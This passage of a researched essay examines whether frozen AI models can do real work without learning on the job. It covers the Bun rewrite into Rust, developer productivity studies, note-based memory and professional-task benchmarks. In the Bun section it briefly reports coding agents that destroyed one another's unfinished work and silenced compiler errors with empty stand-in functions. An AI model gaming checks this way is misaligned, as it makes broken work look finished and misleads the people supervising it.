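*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the most ambitious use of this stored knowledge so far. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. He wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory by hand, and Bun kept crashing because its code released memory twice or leaking because it never released it. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner thought that three engineers who knew the code would need about a year to translate it and could do nothing else for users in that time.

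In May 2026 Sumner did it in 11 days, as the only engineer, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at a time. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, or 31 cents per line of the old code. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic was his employer, having bought Bun the previous December. This account of the work is Sumner's own.

Sumner began by spending about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, which Claude wrote up as a guide. Other copies of Claude then worked out from the code how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, and recorded this in a second file. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation and two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning,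 and were told to assume the code was wrong.

None of the new code ran at first. After Claude sorted out some circular dependencies, the Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. They then worked through the failing tests. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms.

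The task suited a frozen model unusually well. The old code was a complete specification, so nobody had to decide what Bun ought to do, and Sumner asked for a translation that stayed as close to the original as possible. The tests mattered just as much. They were written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions. They made more than a million checks on each platform. Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog, called this a "crucial enabling factor". An agent could find out within minutes whether its work was right, whereas an agent that chooses podcast clips has to wait for Patel's opinion.

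Some learning still happened on the job, but it was stored in Sumner's instructions, while the model's weights stayed the same. Early on, the agents ran commands that wiped out one another's unfinished work, so he had Claude add a rule against those commands. Later, they began silencing compiler errors by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, and writing long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and the problem stopped within a few hours. In general, he corrected the process that produced the bad code and left the code itself to the agents.

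He also knew Bun better than anyone, having written the first version himself over a year. The port therefore shows that one experienced employee can pass on enough of his knowledge, in a few hours of conversation and 11 days of supervision, for frozen models to do the rest. We can't tell from it what the models could do without such an employee.

The translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For instance, Bun's Zig code could check a condition and perform a necessary step in the same line. The equivalent line in Rust is left out of the version that users get, so the step was left out too. Another fault was closer to forgetting, as an agent had put in a temporary value with a comment that a later phase would replace it, but nobody did. This cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from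 8.4 million to 270,272, which real projects exceeded.

Sumner reports that Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since June and that hardly anyone noticed the switch. Willison checked his own copy of Claude Code and found a version of Bun newer than any public release, which supports the claim. It will take a few years to find out whether the new code is as easy to maintain as the old.

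### From faster coding to shipped software

Capable agents may not help companies produce far more software. Early in 2025, the research organisation METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working in repositories they already knew. For each of 246 tasks, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial as the largest field study of such developers.

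The AI's inability to learn on the job plausibly explains part of the delay. The developers had years of experience with their projects while the AI had none, and METR listed unwritten knowledge among the factors that probably contributed. But the trial compared people with and without AI, not AI with and without experience, so it doesn't show how much of the delay came from the AI's lack of experience and how much from the models making too many mistakes.

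METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It reported in February 2026 that developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR considered the data unreliable, mainly because many developers kept out of the trial tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI, which probably hid some of the benefit. Still, the estimate for the original developers moved from a slowdown towards a speed-up. The models in the second trial were no more able to learn from their work than those in the first, so the change more likely came from better training before release and better tools.

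When Patel raised the first trial with Amodei, Amodei said the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable. But he put the overall speed-up from coding models at only 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier, even though some engineers there no longer wrote code. He explained the gap with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the time taken by the other parts of a process limits the benefit of speeding up one part.

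He and colleagues followed a single company for much longer. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software firm told its developers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The firm did not limit spending on the tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers started using AI in different months, the researchers could compare the change in each one's output after starting with the change among developers whose AI use had stayed the same.

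Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The estimate that He and colleagues prefer attributes a 46% increase to AI and the rest of the growth to company-wide trends. Two other methods, which compare AI users only with developers who had not yet started using it, gave smaller average effects of about 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically conclusive. The developers did not seem to be gaming the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, but nobody measured how much the extra code was worth.

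Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and had roughly doubled after nine months of use. Developers may have been learning which tasks to hand over and how to describe them, but better models also came out during those months, and He and colleagues could not separate the two effects. When they tested an invented model release in August 2025, a month without a real one, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real releases.

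Much of the extra work fell on code review. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes, which is reassuring, but this measure would miss slow damage to the design of the code.

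Agents that learned on the job might have needed somewhat less review, because an agent that remembered a reviewer's past objections would make the same mistake less often. But companies also review the work of engineers who have been there for ten years, and doubling the amount of that work would strain the reviewers too.

One result in the same study fits Patel's view better. AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which was too small to distinguish from no effect. If a repository contained everything an engineer needs to know, its age should not be a great obstacle. The core of this company's product dates from 2012, and much of the reasoning behind it may survive only in people's memories. However, the newer repositories also use more modern technology, which may suit the models better, and He and colleagues could not tell the two explanations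 apart.

Some projects skip review, so it is not always the bottleneck. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests made by a person together with AI closed without explicit review. About 67.5% came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing. Without review, a change may come from a model and a contributor who don't know the project well, and nobody who does checks their work. This is a poor way to use a frozen model, because the project's experienced developers could have supplied the knowledge it lacked.

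Demirer and colleagues studied how much new code reaches users. They combined public data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for hosting code, with records of when these developers adopted AI tools. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI today use it privately.

The effect shrank at each stage from writing code to releasing it. Developers who used every available kind of tool recorded 180% more *commits*, the small bundles of changes that make up a project's history. They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases, the numbered versions that people can install. For interactive agents alone, the increases were 741% in lines of code, 65% in pull requests and 20% in releases.

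Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with fresh effort, such as reviewing, coordinating and deciding what to release. Suppose that the earlier stage produces *A* times as much as before while the effort at the next stage stays the same. Output there then grows by a factor of

*G* = [*θA^ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

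Here *θ* measures how heavily the stage relies on the earlier stage's output. If *θ* is 0.5, one per cent more code initially yields half a per cent more output. The values of *θ* below are illustrative. The other parameter, *σ*, is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra code can make up for a lack of human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate *σ* at 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort and that *ρ* is −3.

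| Growth in code (*A*) | Growth at the next stage if *θ* = 0.5 | Growth at the next stage if *θ* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 21% | 49% |
| 10 times | 26% | 71% |
| Unlimited | 26% | 71% |

Beyond a certain point, more code achieves almost nothing, however good the agent is at writing it. Raising output further requires more people at the later stages, or AI that can do some of their work. Learning on the job could help, because in the model an hour of human review makes a certain amount of AI output usable, and an agent that had learned the project's conventions would presumably raise that amount. But so would a better frozen AI model, or one with better notes, and the data aren't enough to tell which of these would help most.

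Demand also limits the value of coding agents. Demirer and colleagues also counted new applications in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose after mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. Either the extra apps were poor or users had not discovered them. An agent with a year's experience of the codebase might have made better apps, but it could not have given people more time to use them. The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, where a change can be valuable without appearing in a store.

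### When the same code has to change again and again

An agent's lack of experience is easier to see when it returns to code it has worked on before. As the context window fills up in a long session, Claude Code can replace the conversation with a summary to free space. In his 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel wrote that Claude Code would often then undo an optimisation he had worked hard on with it, because the summary left out the reason for it.

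The faster code was still in the repository, but nothing there explained why it looked so odd. A comment beside the code, or a test that fails when the program slows down, would probably have protected it. A good engineer leaves these for colleagues, but she also remembers the reason herself, even when she forgets to write it down. Claude Code had only the summary. How far better notes can solve this problem is an open question in other kinds of work too.

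*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested the problem systematically. It contains 36 programming problems, split into a total of 196 stages, in which the agent has to keep extending its own code. Most coding benchmarks set a task once and check the answer. In one of the problems, the agent builds a tool for searching Python files, and later has to add other languages and more complicated kinds of search. An agent that wrote its first version for Python alone then has a lot to rewrite. At each stage, the agent gets the new requirements and its existing code, but not the earlier conversation, and it never sees the tests.

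None of the 15 models got through a single problem without failing a test. The best, GPT 5.5, fully passed 14.8% of the stages. This is a strict measure, because a stage counts as passed only if all the tests from earlier stages still pass too, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of the stages when only the new tests counted, and 66.8% when only the most basic ones did.

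The quality of the code also declined. Orlanski and colleagues gave each function a weight,

*mass* = *complexity* × √*lines*

where complexity is roughly the number of separate paths through the function. They then defined *erosion* as the share of a program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Consider a program with one function of 100 lines and a complexity of 12, and five functions of 16 lines and a complexity of 3. The large function has a mass of 120 and the small ones have 12 each, so erosion is 120/180, or 0.67. That is close to the agents' average of 0.68. In 473 Python repositories written mostly by people, the average was 0.34. Erosion increased over the course of 77% of the agents' attempts, compared with 53% of the human repositories.

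The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. No human programmers attempted the same problems, and a stage that adds a major feature is a much bigger step than a typical change to an established project. The tests also left out Claude Fable 5, the model Sumner used. Even so, the agents followed a recognisable pattern of adding each new requirement to whichever function was nearest. In one case, Opus 4.7 let a program's main function grow from 38 lines to 240.

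Poor judgement about design seems at least as likely a cause of this as the missing conversation, because the agents could see all their own code, and a function of 240 lines is hard to overlook. Developers could train better judgement before release by rewarding models for code that is still easy to change several stages later. OpenAI's models show some progress, with average erosion falling from 0.73 for GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT 5.5, but erosion in Anthropic's models rose from 0.70 for Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7.

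When Orlanski and colleagues told models which bad habits to avoid, the code started out cleaner but then generally got worse at about the same rate as without the instructions. GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages it fully passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. An employee who had struggled with her own tangled code at stage three might well write stage four differently, which is the kind of improvement Patel finds missing.

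However, a company could have that code cleaned up. Engineers regularly set aside time to reorganise code without adding features, and Sumner had his agents do the same, removing duplication in separate rounds once the tests were passing. Every stage of SlopCodeBench requires a new feature and none is set aside for clean-up, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a frozen model could clean up its own code if told to.

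## Written notes in place of weight updates

A one-sentence note could have given Claude Code the reason it lacked when it undid Patel's optimisation. A company might therefore get much of the benefit of an experienced worker from a frozen model that writes down what it learns and reads those notes in later sessions. Supporters call this *prosaic continual learning*. They assume researchers make no breakthrough in updating weights after release, and they expect notes to provide most of the practical value anyway.

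### Short memories and long documentation

Suppose a model answers the phone for a plumbing firm. During the day, calls, price lists and messages from the plumbers fill its context window. Before the session ends, the model writes two kinds of text. *Memories* are short notes that the model should see in every later session, such as one customer's preference for written quotes or the location of the parts file. *Documentation* is a much longer account of what the model did and found out, such as six months of supplier delays and the reason for each.

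The next morning, the software loads all the memories into the context window but leaves the documentation on disk, where the model can search it as needed. When the developer releases a new model, the firm gives it the old notes, which it first corrects and shortens. The notes carry the firm's knowledge from one frozen model to the next, while ordinary training improves general ability.

Many programmers already do this with a short instruction file that every new coding agent reads and that points to longer documents. The proposal amounts to building a written record for other jobs like the one a repository provides in software.

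Notes have some practical advantages over separate weights for each customer. A firm's private data never enters the model, and the firm can read the notes and delete any that are wrong. Providers also save money by running many customers' requests through the same weights at once, and *Are we in a continual learning overhang* argues that weights which differ between customers would prevent this. The essay still predicts that some large companies will pay for their own continually updated weights, since a single senior engineer can cost more than $200,000 a year, though a plumbing firm probably would not.

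### Training a model to write useful notes

Writing good notes is difficult. The notes need to contain what a fresh copy of the model would lack, so the model has to distinguish what it read in the current session from what was already in its weights. It also has to predict how the fresh copy will respond to the notes. Early memory features often stored trivia, and some models still bring up stored notes that are irrelevant to the question.

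Developers could train this skill before release with reinforcement learning. After each task, the model would write its notes, and new copies would then use them on further tasks. The model's reward would depend on how well all the copies did:

*reward* = *average score across the sessions* − *λ* × *length of the memories*

where *λ* sets the penalty for each token. Without a penalty, the memories would grow until they no longer fitted into the context window. The developer could also run many sessions in a row, so that the model learned to correct old notes as well as write new ones.

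The choice of later tasks strongly affects which memories training rewards. One suggested mix is 89% similar tasks, 10% unrelated tasks and 1% exact repeats. A 2,000-token memory containing the full solution to the original task might add 50 points on exact repeats and nothing elsewhere, for an average gain of 0.5 points. A 20-token memory naming the command that runs the company's tests might add 5 points on similar tasks and repeats but distract the model on unrelated tasks, lowering its score there by 2 points, for an average gain of 4.3. With a penalty of one point per 1,000 tokens, the long memory scores −1.5 and the short one 4.28, so training would favour the short one.

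This is only a sketch of a method. The length penalty might push models towards a dense shorthand that people cannot read, so the firm could no longer check the notes.

### How long the notes would fit

Let *W* be the size of the context window, *U* the space that a task needs, and *m* the number of tokens of new memories each day. The memories fill the remaining space after

*D* = (*W* − *U*)/*m* days

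Suppose a model has a context window of one million tokens and sets aside 500,000 for the task, leaving 500,000 for memories. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens about each, that space fills up in 50 days.

| New memories each day | Window of 1 million tokens | Window of 2 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 50 days | 150 days |
| 1,000 tokens | 500 days | 1,500 days |

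Ten thousand tokens is about 7,500 words, far more than anyone memorises in a day's work. Most memories could also be pointers to the documentation, which takes up no space in context until the model opens it. So the lower figure seems more realistic for most jobs.

Even 10,000 tokens of notes a day may be manageable if new models shorten the notes they inherit. Suppose a new model is released every 50 days and cuts the existing notes to half their length. The notes would reach 500,000 tokens before the first release, 750,000 before the second and 875,000 before the third. They would never exceed a million, so they would always fit in a window of 1.5 million tokens. But older notes would be halved again at each release, and after six releases, or 300 days, the 10,000 tokens from any one day would be reduced to about 156.

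A simpler approach would be to keep everything in the context window instead of summarizing it. If a person reads or thinks about 40,000 tokens a day, that comes to 1.2 million tokens in a month and about 44 million in three years. The three-year total is about 22 times the size of a two-million-token window, though windows may eventually grow large enough to hold it. Notes of 1,000 tokens a day would be one-fortieth as long as the full record.

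Nobody has yet shown that a model could make good use of 44 million tokens of context. Each copy of the model also has its own context. If a thousand copies each spend three years at a different firm, no context window will hold all their records, but a developer with permission to use the records could train one model on them.

### Lambert's reply to Patel

The case for notes doesn't depend on them working like human memory. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, Nathan Lambert (2025) thinks Patel is wrong to want language models to resemble people. He compares AI to aviation, saying the industry is no longer trying to build a bird and is instead trying to get from the Wright brothers' aeroplane to the Boeing 737 as fast as possible. He says language models will learn continually, but not in the way people do, and he takes the same view of their reasoning.

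He expects this to come from better handling of context. He thought models were starting to manage the large amount of context and quick thinking that human work requires, and ChatGPT's memory feature had already become much more useful to him. In August 2025 he predicted that with the models of the next 18 months, or by early 2027, the feature would "start to appear magical". He thinks true continual learning will eventually arrive as a new type of AI, but that the current course of progress does not depend on it.

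Lambert partly changes the subject, however. Patel had complained that he couldn't get humanlike labour out of a model. Lambert answers that we may not want humanlike labour, because AI can be very valuable by helping people do their jobs. That may well be true, but Patel would still need his editors. The aeroplane comparison works because passengers only want to arrive, whether or not the wings flap. It carries over to a job if the employer wants only the output, and if notes can keep improving that output for as long as a person would have kept improving it.

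### What happens as notes accumulate

Several experiments from 2026 test the second condition. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights recorded in an external memory whether its work succeeded and how people corrected it. With Mistral Large as the model, the agent succeeded on the first try 2.6 times as often as a version that could only search a fixed set of documents. It also solved 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed. The notes kept their value when moved from one model to another, which a firm needs in order to change models without losing its experience.

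Results from longer use are less encouraging. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave agents a long stream of puzzles based on ARC-AGI, in which the solver works out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. The puzzles came from a small number of families, so lessons from earlier puzzles should have helped with later ones. Each agent could inspect, revise and delete its notes, and the researchers measured its accuracy over 400 steps.

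| Model | Without notes | Best with notes | With notes after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models were more accurate with notes at first, though GPT-5.5 improved so little that the gain may have been chance. Then their accuracy fell. By the end, only Claude Sonnet 5 was still more accurate than it would have been without notes.

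The notes got worse even when the model learned only from correct material. Zhang and colleagues took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved unaided, gave it the right answers, and had it update its notes after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only ten of the 19. Picking puzzles the model had already solved exaggerates the fall, because some of those successes were lucky. But in ten repeat runs on a wider set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy dropped from 58.5% without notes to 38.5% after ten rounds.

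Rewriting the notes was the main cause. When GPT-5.4 wrote its notes on all 19 puzzles at once, it still solved every one. In a separate test on the puzzle stream, the model scored 43% when it revised its existing notes at every step and 64% when it could add and delete notes but not edit them. It scored highest, at 77%, when it kept the raw records of past puzzles and wrote no lessons. Padding the context to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points, so the length of the text was not the cause.

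Zhang and colleagues found that models can spoil notes in several ways when they rewrite them. Models merged lessons from puzzles that only looked alike. They also left out when a lesson applies. In a simulated household, for example, advice about moving an object interfered with tasks where the agent had to clean the object first. In a simulated online shop, one stored procedure led the agent to keep clicking to the next page and never buy anything. The agent did better once the researchers removed that procedure.

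For prosaic continual learning, this is a warning about having each new model shorten the memories it inherits. In the example with a release every 50 days, a lesson from 300 days ago has been rewritten six times, and each rewrite could have dropped a condition that mattered. As a fairly simple precaution, the firm can keep the documentation as a permanent record that no model may edit, and have each new model write its memories from that record instead of from the previous memories. Disk space is cheap, so only the memories have to be short. The record will eventually be too long to read in one go, though, and Zhang and colleagues accept that raw records alone can't be the long-term answer.

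Models might also get better at rewriting their notes if developers trained them to do it. In the puzzle experiment, stronger models peaked at a higher level but still declined. Better instructions recovered only part of the loss, mainly by telling the model to distrust its notes. Neither result shows that the training scheme with later sessions would fail, since that scheme would penalise this kind of damage.

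Notes may help agents mainly by giving them a better first solution. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared five agents on sequences of research tasks, with and without what they had stored from earlier tasks. Stored experience improved all five agents' scores on a measure of how quickly they reached good solutions, by amounts ranging from 3 points for GPT-5.4 to 21.3 for Kimi K3. For four of them, the average advantage was larger on every later task than on the first. However, agents without stored experience often nearly caught up by the deadline. When the researchers subtracted the score of each agent's first valid solution, the advantage became negative for every agent, though only slightly for some.

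Stored experience therefore gave these agents a better or earlier start but did not make them improve faster afterwards. An employer would still pay for such a start, since a worker who needs no orientation each morning saves time. But it falls short of what Patel values in his editors, who after six months reach a standard they could not have reached in their first week, however much extra time they had.

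*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to paid work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 sequences of five assignments, with later assignments building on earlier ones. In one sequence, the agent maintains an old computer chip design for a company. It has to find out which published fixes affect the chip, diagnose a faulty counter, adapt a fix, get the design past a security review, and write a notice of known faults for customers. The agent may keep notes throughout, but its weights stay fixed, and it must pass each assignment before starting the next.

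The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed all five assignments in 28 of the 120 sequences, even with feedback and a second attempt at each assignment. The number of sequences still going after each assignment was 103, 68, 47, 40 and 28. The agent passed the first assignment in 86% of sequences, and each later assignment in 66% to 85% of the sequences that reached it. The pass rate did not decline steadily after the second assignment, even though the later checklists were longer, but the surviving sequences may have been the easier ones. A submission had to satisfy every item on a checklist, and checklists averaged 27 items, so many failures were probably near misses. The experiment had no comparison group of agents whose notes were wiped between tasks, so we can't tell how much the notes helped, only that frozen models with notes were still unreliable over a sequence of assignments.

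### Skill that nobody can write down

All these agents could put what they had learned into words, but much human skill is hard to describe. An experienced nurse may notice that something is wrong with a patient before she can say why, and Patel's saxophone students show how little written advice can do for a beginner.

Raw records help with some of this, because an example can convey a skill that its author can't explain. In the simulated household, GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded at 54% of tasks with no memory, 58–85% with four systems that wrote down lessons, and 90% with complete records of past attempts. But in a simulation of everyday apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 did best with one of the lesson-writing systems. Still, a firm that wants a model to learn its house style should probably save the edited documents as well as a list of rules. Examples only help if someone has recorded the work in a form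 that a model can read, which is true of edited text but not of a nurse's glance across a ward.

Steven Byrnes, in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, objects that notes can hold information but not knowledge, by which he means new ways of understanding the world. He says no system of notepads would let a 15-year-old skip the 20 years it takes to become a leading expert, and no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

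Byrnes imagines putting a giant textbook on an entirely new science, unlike anything in the training data, into a model's context window without changing the weights. He asks whether the model could understand the science, criticise it and build on it, and answers "absolutely not".

In the discussion below his post, Byrnes gives a testable version of the argument. A developer trains a model on data with all linear algebra removed, then gives it linear algebra textbooks and asks hard questions that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that the model will fail because it passes the text through a fixed number of layers for each token it produces, and within that pass an early layer cannot use what a later layer computes. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. A student learns these in order over several weeks, and her brain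 changes as she learns. The frozen model has to work through the whole sequence again for every token, and Byrnes thinks it will run out of layers.

One commenter replied that the model can write down what the last layer computed, and the first layer can then read it. Reasoning models gain much of their power from this. Byrnes answered that anything the model writes is just more textbook material, so if no textbook can explain eigenvectors within one pass to a reader who has never heard of a matrix, the model's own notes can't either. The commenter thought such a text might exist, because reinforcement learning could teach a model to find explanations that suit it unusually well and to try another when one fails.

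They disagree about how much new understanding a text can convey to a fixed network in one pass. Byrnes says nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* describes a language experiment that offers a little evidence. Researchers had a model learn Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with few speakers, from material in its context. With ordinary in-context learning, the model forgot Manchu when it was given Kalamang. When the researchers replaced some of the frozen layers with ones that kept updating at several different speeds, the model kept almost all of the ability it had when it learned one language alone. This favours changing the weights, but the model was small by current standards, and a new language mostly uses grammatical ideas that a model has already seen.

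The title of Byrnes's post refers to a related argument about training. Suppose a program learns the video game Breakout by trial and error, adjusting its weights over a million rounds. If someone trains a second network to predict the program's recorded moves and then freezes that network, the copy may play as well as anything in the recording. But to keep improving as the original would, the copy would have to reproduce with fixed weights what the original does by changing its weights millions of times. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to get the result of all those steps is to carry them out. He would expect a language model to be able to imitate someone who has studied category theory for a month, because its training data covers category theory, but not someone who spends years creating a new field.

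This second argument applies most directly to models trained only to imitate. A model rewarded for writing notes that help later copies would be learning something that no human text demonstrates. The linear algebra argument would still apply to such a model, because that argument is about the frozen network, not how it was trained.

### Work that creates new knowledge

Byrnes's objection does not apply to most of today's paid work. He thinks that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do a typical eight-hour programming task by combining familiar ideas, without learning new ones. An unfamiliar customer database would provide new information, but the programmer would already understand what a database is. Similarly, the plumbing firm's model needs information about which supplier is late, but does not need to learn the concept of lateness.

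Andrew Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, reaches a similar conclusion on technical grounds. He thinks researchers spent too long on catastrophic forgetting, which larger models and broad training have greatly reduced. The remaining problem is *cumulative* learning, in which each thing learned makes the next one easier. A mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts picks up another faster, and may understand the old ones better as a result. Language models often learn well within a context, but nobody has a general recipe for carrying what they learn beyond it. Notes help, but only a limited number fit in a model's context. Still, Lampinen cautions that continual learning is not obviously necessary for any particular goal. A model may learn a new area of mathematics less efficiently than a mathematician does and still discover something in it,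 as he says models recently appear to have done.

So the case for changing the weights is strongest when work creates concepts that no training set holds and then builds further concepts on top of them. How soon this becomes a problem depends on how long the new concepts stay out of training. Suppose that a field adds *r* layers of new concepts a year, each resting on the last, and that a model can cope with *k* layers beyond its training by reading about them. If the model's training data is *L* years out of date, notes are enough as long as

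*r* × *L* ≤ *k*

Suppose a field adds a layer every two years and a model can cope with two layers. If the field publishes its results and developers train a new model on them every year, the model is never more than about half a layer behind. If a company keeps the same work secret, *L* counts from the start of the project, and after four years the model can no longer cope. Nobody has measured *k*, but Byrnes evidently believes it is close to zero for difficult ideas, while his critics believe it could be much larger.

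His thought experiment about AI researchers sealed in a data centre for a hundred years therefore makes the problem look more common than it is. In the real economy, most new science reaches the next training set within a year or two. The exceptions come from organisations that work for years on ideas they don't publish, such as a chip manufacturer with its own production process or a drug company with its own theory of a disease.

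Even they may not need a model that learns continually. Byrnes's argument implies that new concepts must get into the weights, but not that they must get there every day. The drug company could fine-tune a model once a year on its internal papers. But a year of one company's papers is very little text for training, and a model may not reliably learn a new way of thinking from it. Lampinen describes one remedy researchers are exploring, in which the model works through the material, writes out what follows from it, and then trains on those conclusions as well. If that works, periodic retraining would be enough for the drug company too, unless its scientists needed the model to use this month's idea to come up with the next one.

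## Paid work that comes with a full brief

A plumbing firm's model needs notes because it deals with the same customers and suppliers repeatedly. Plenty of paid work involves no ongoing relationship. A client sends a written brief and some files, a professional does the work, and the two may never deal with each other again. Frozen models ought to do well here because the client has already written down the details specific to the case.

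Two benchmarks from October 2025 test AI systems on paid work that comes with a full brief. By February 2026, the best model matched or beat human experts in about three out of four comparisons on GDPval, a set of professional tasks. The best model at that time succeeded on about 4% of the Remote Labor Index, a set of whole freelance projects.

### Professional tasks with the files attached

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations that together earn $3 trillion a year. They come from the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of the US economy. In each sector, OpenAI picked about five occupations with the highest total pay among those that people do mostly on a computer. An occupation qualified if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital, with frequent and important tasks given more weight.

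Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks take an expert about seven hours each on average. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one in which a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to turn two field investigators' reports and some images into a report on an insurance claim.

Other experts from the same occupation graded the results for 220 of the tasks. They saw the request, the files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, which they ranked. Each comparison took over an hour. Two graders agreed only 71% of the time. The comparisons also weren't perfectly blind, because Grok's work occasionally mentioned Grok.

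Claude Opus 4.1 came top in the first results, with graders rating 47.6% of its work as good as the expert's or better. Brand and Burnham give 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro in February 2026 (60% wins and 14% ties). They note that about 5% of the tasks, such as one that asks for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025, had probably become easier with time, but this is too few to explain the increase. OpenAI now has an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer assignments from consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. Without a starting score, we can't tell from this gain how close the model is to a professional.

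AI has also improved on tasks outside OpenAI's set. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 ratings by experienced workers on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI mostly improves steadily across many tasks at once, with little evidence of sudden jumps in a few. They included only tasks that a language model could plausibly attempt, so the result is weak evidence about the rest of a job.

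GDPval is a demanding test of frozen models because it compares them with experts who have years of experience. A model that matches them has learned in training much of what people learn by practising that occupation. But experience with particular employers gives the experts little advantage, because each prompt supplies the background the task requires. GDPval also excludes tasks that involve extensive unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people, which take up much of a new employee's first months.

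### The cost of checking

A model can lose to an expert and still do usable work. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate GPT-5's work on tasks where it had lost. These experts most often found the work acceptable but weaker than the human's, and in 23% of ratings they preferred the model's version. They judged the work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of ratings, including about 3% where they judged it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

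Somebody has to find those failures. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who tries the model once, checks the result, and does the whole task herself if it isn't good enough. Her expected time is

*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

where *M* is the time the model takes, *R* is the time she spends checking, *w* is the chance that she accepts the work, and *H* is the time she would need to do the task alone. On average *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and had a *w* of 39%. The other two rows in this table are this reference's own calculations, and assume that the model's time and the checking time stay the same.

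| Share of the model's work that the expert accepts (*w*) | Average time per task | Speed-up over working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 39% (GPT-5) | 360 minutes | 1.1 times |
| 74% | 219 minutes | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 114 minutes | 3.6 times |

If the expert checks everything the model does, she works less than four times as fast as she would alone, even if the model never fails. To save more time, she has to check less. Managers do this with new employees, reading their work closely at first and only occasionally later. A company could do the same with a frozen model by counting its errors over thousands of tasks, restarting the count after each upgrade.

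GPT-5 was far from that point. If it lost about 61% of comparisons and 3% of those losses were catastrophic, roughly one task in 55 ended in catastrophe. The formula doesn't include the cost of a catastrophe that the expert misses.

### When the prompt leaves things out

Patwardhan and colleagues also tested less complete briefs by cutting the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length. The shorter prompts left out where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem, and detailed formatting instructions. GPT-5 did worse with them and had particular trouble working out the missing context.

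This supports Patel's side of the argument, but it mixes several kinds of missing knowledge. A model can find data in a file by searching harder. A good professional should know how to approach a problem in her field, so training before release could teach a model that too. Only the preferred format is clearly something a worker would have to learn from the client. Patwardhan and colleagues tested only GPT-5 on the short prompts, so we also don't know how much an expert new to the client would have struggled with them.

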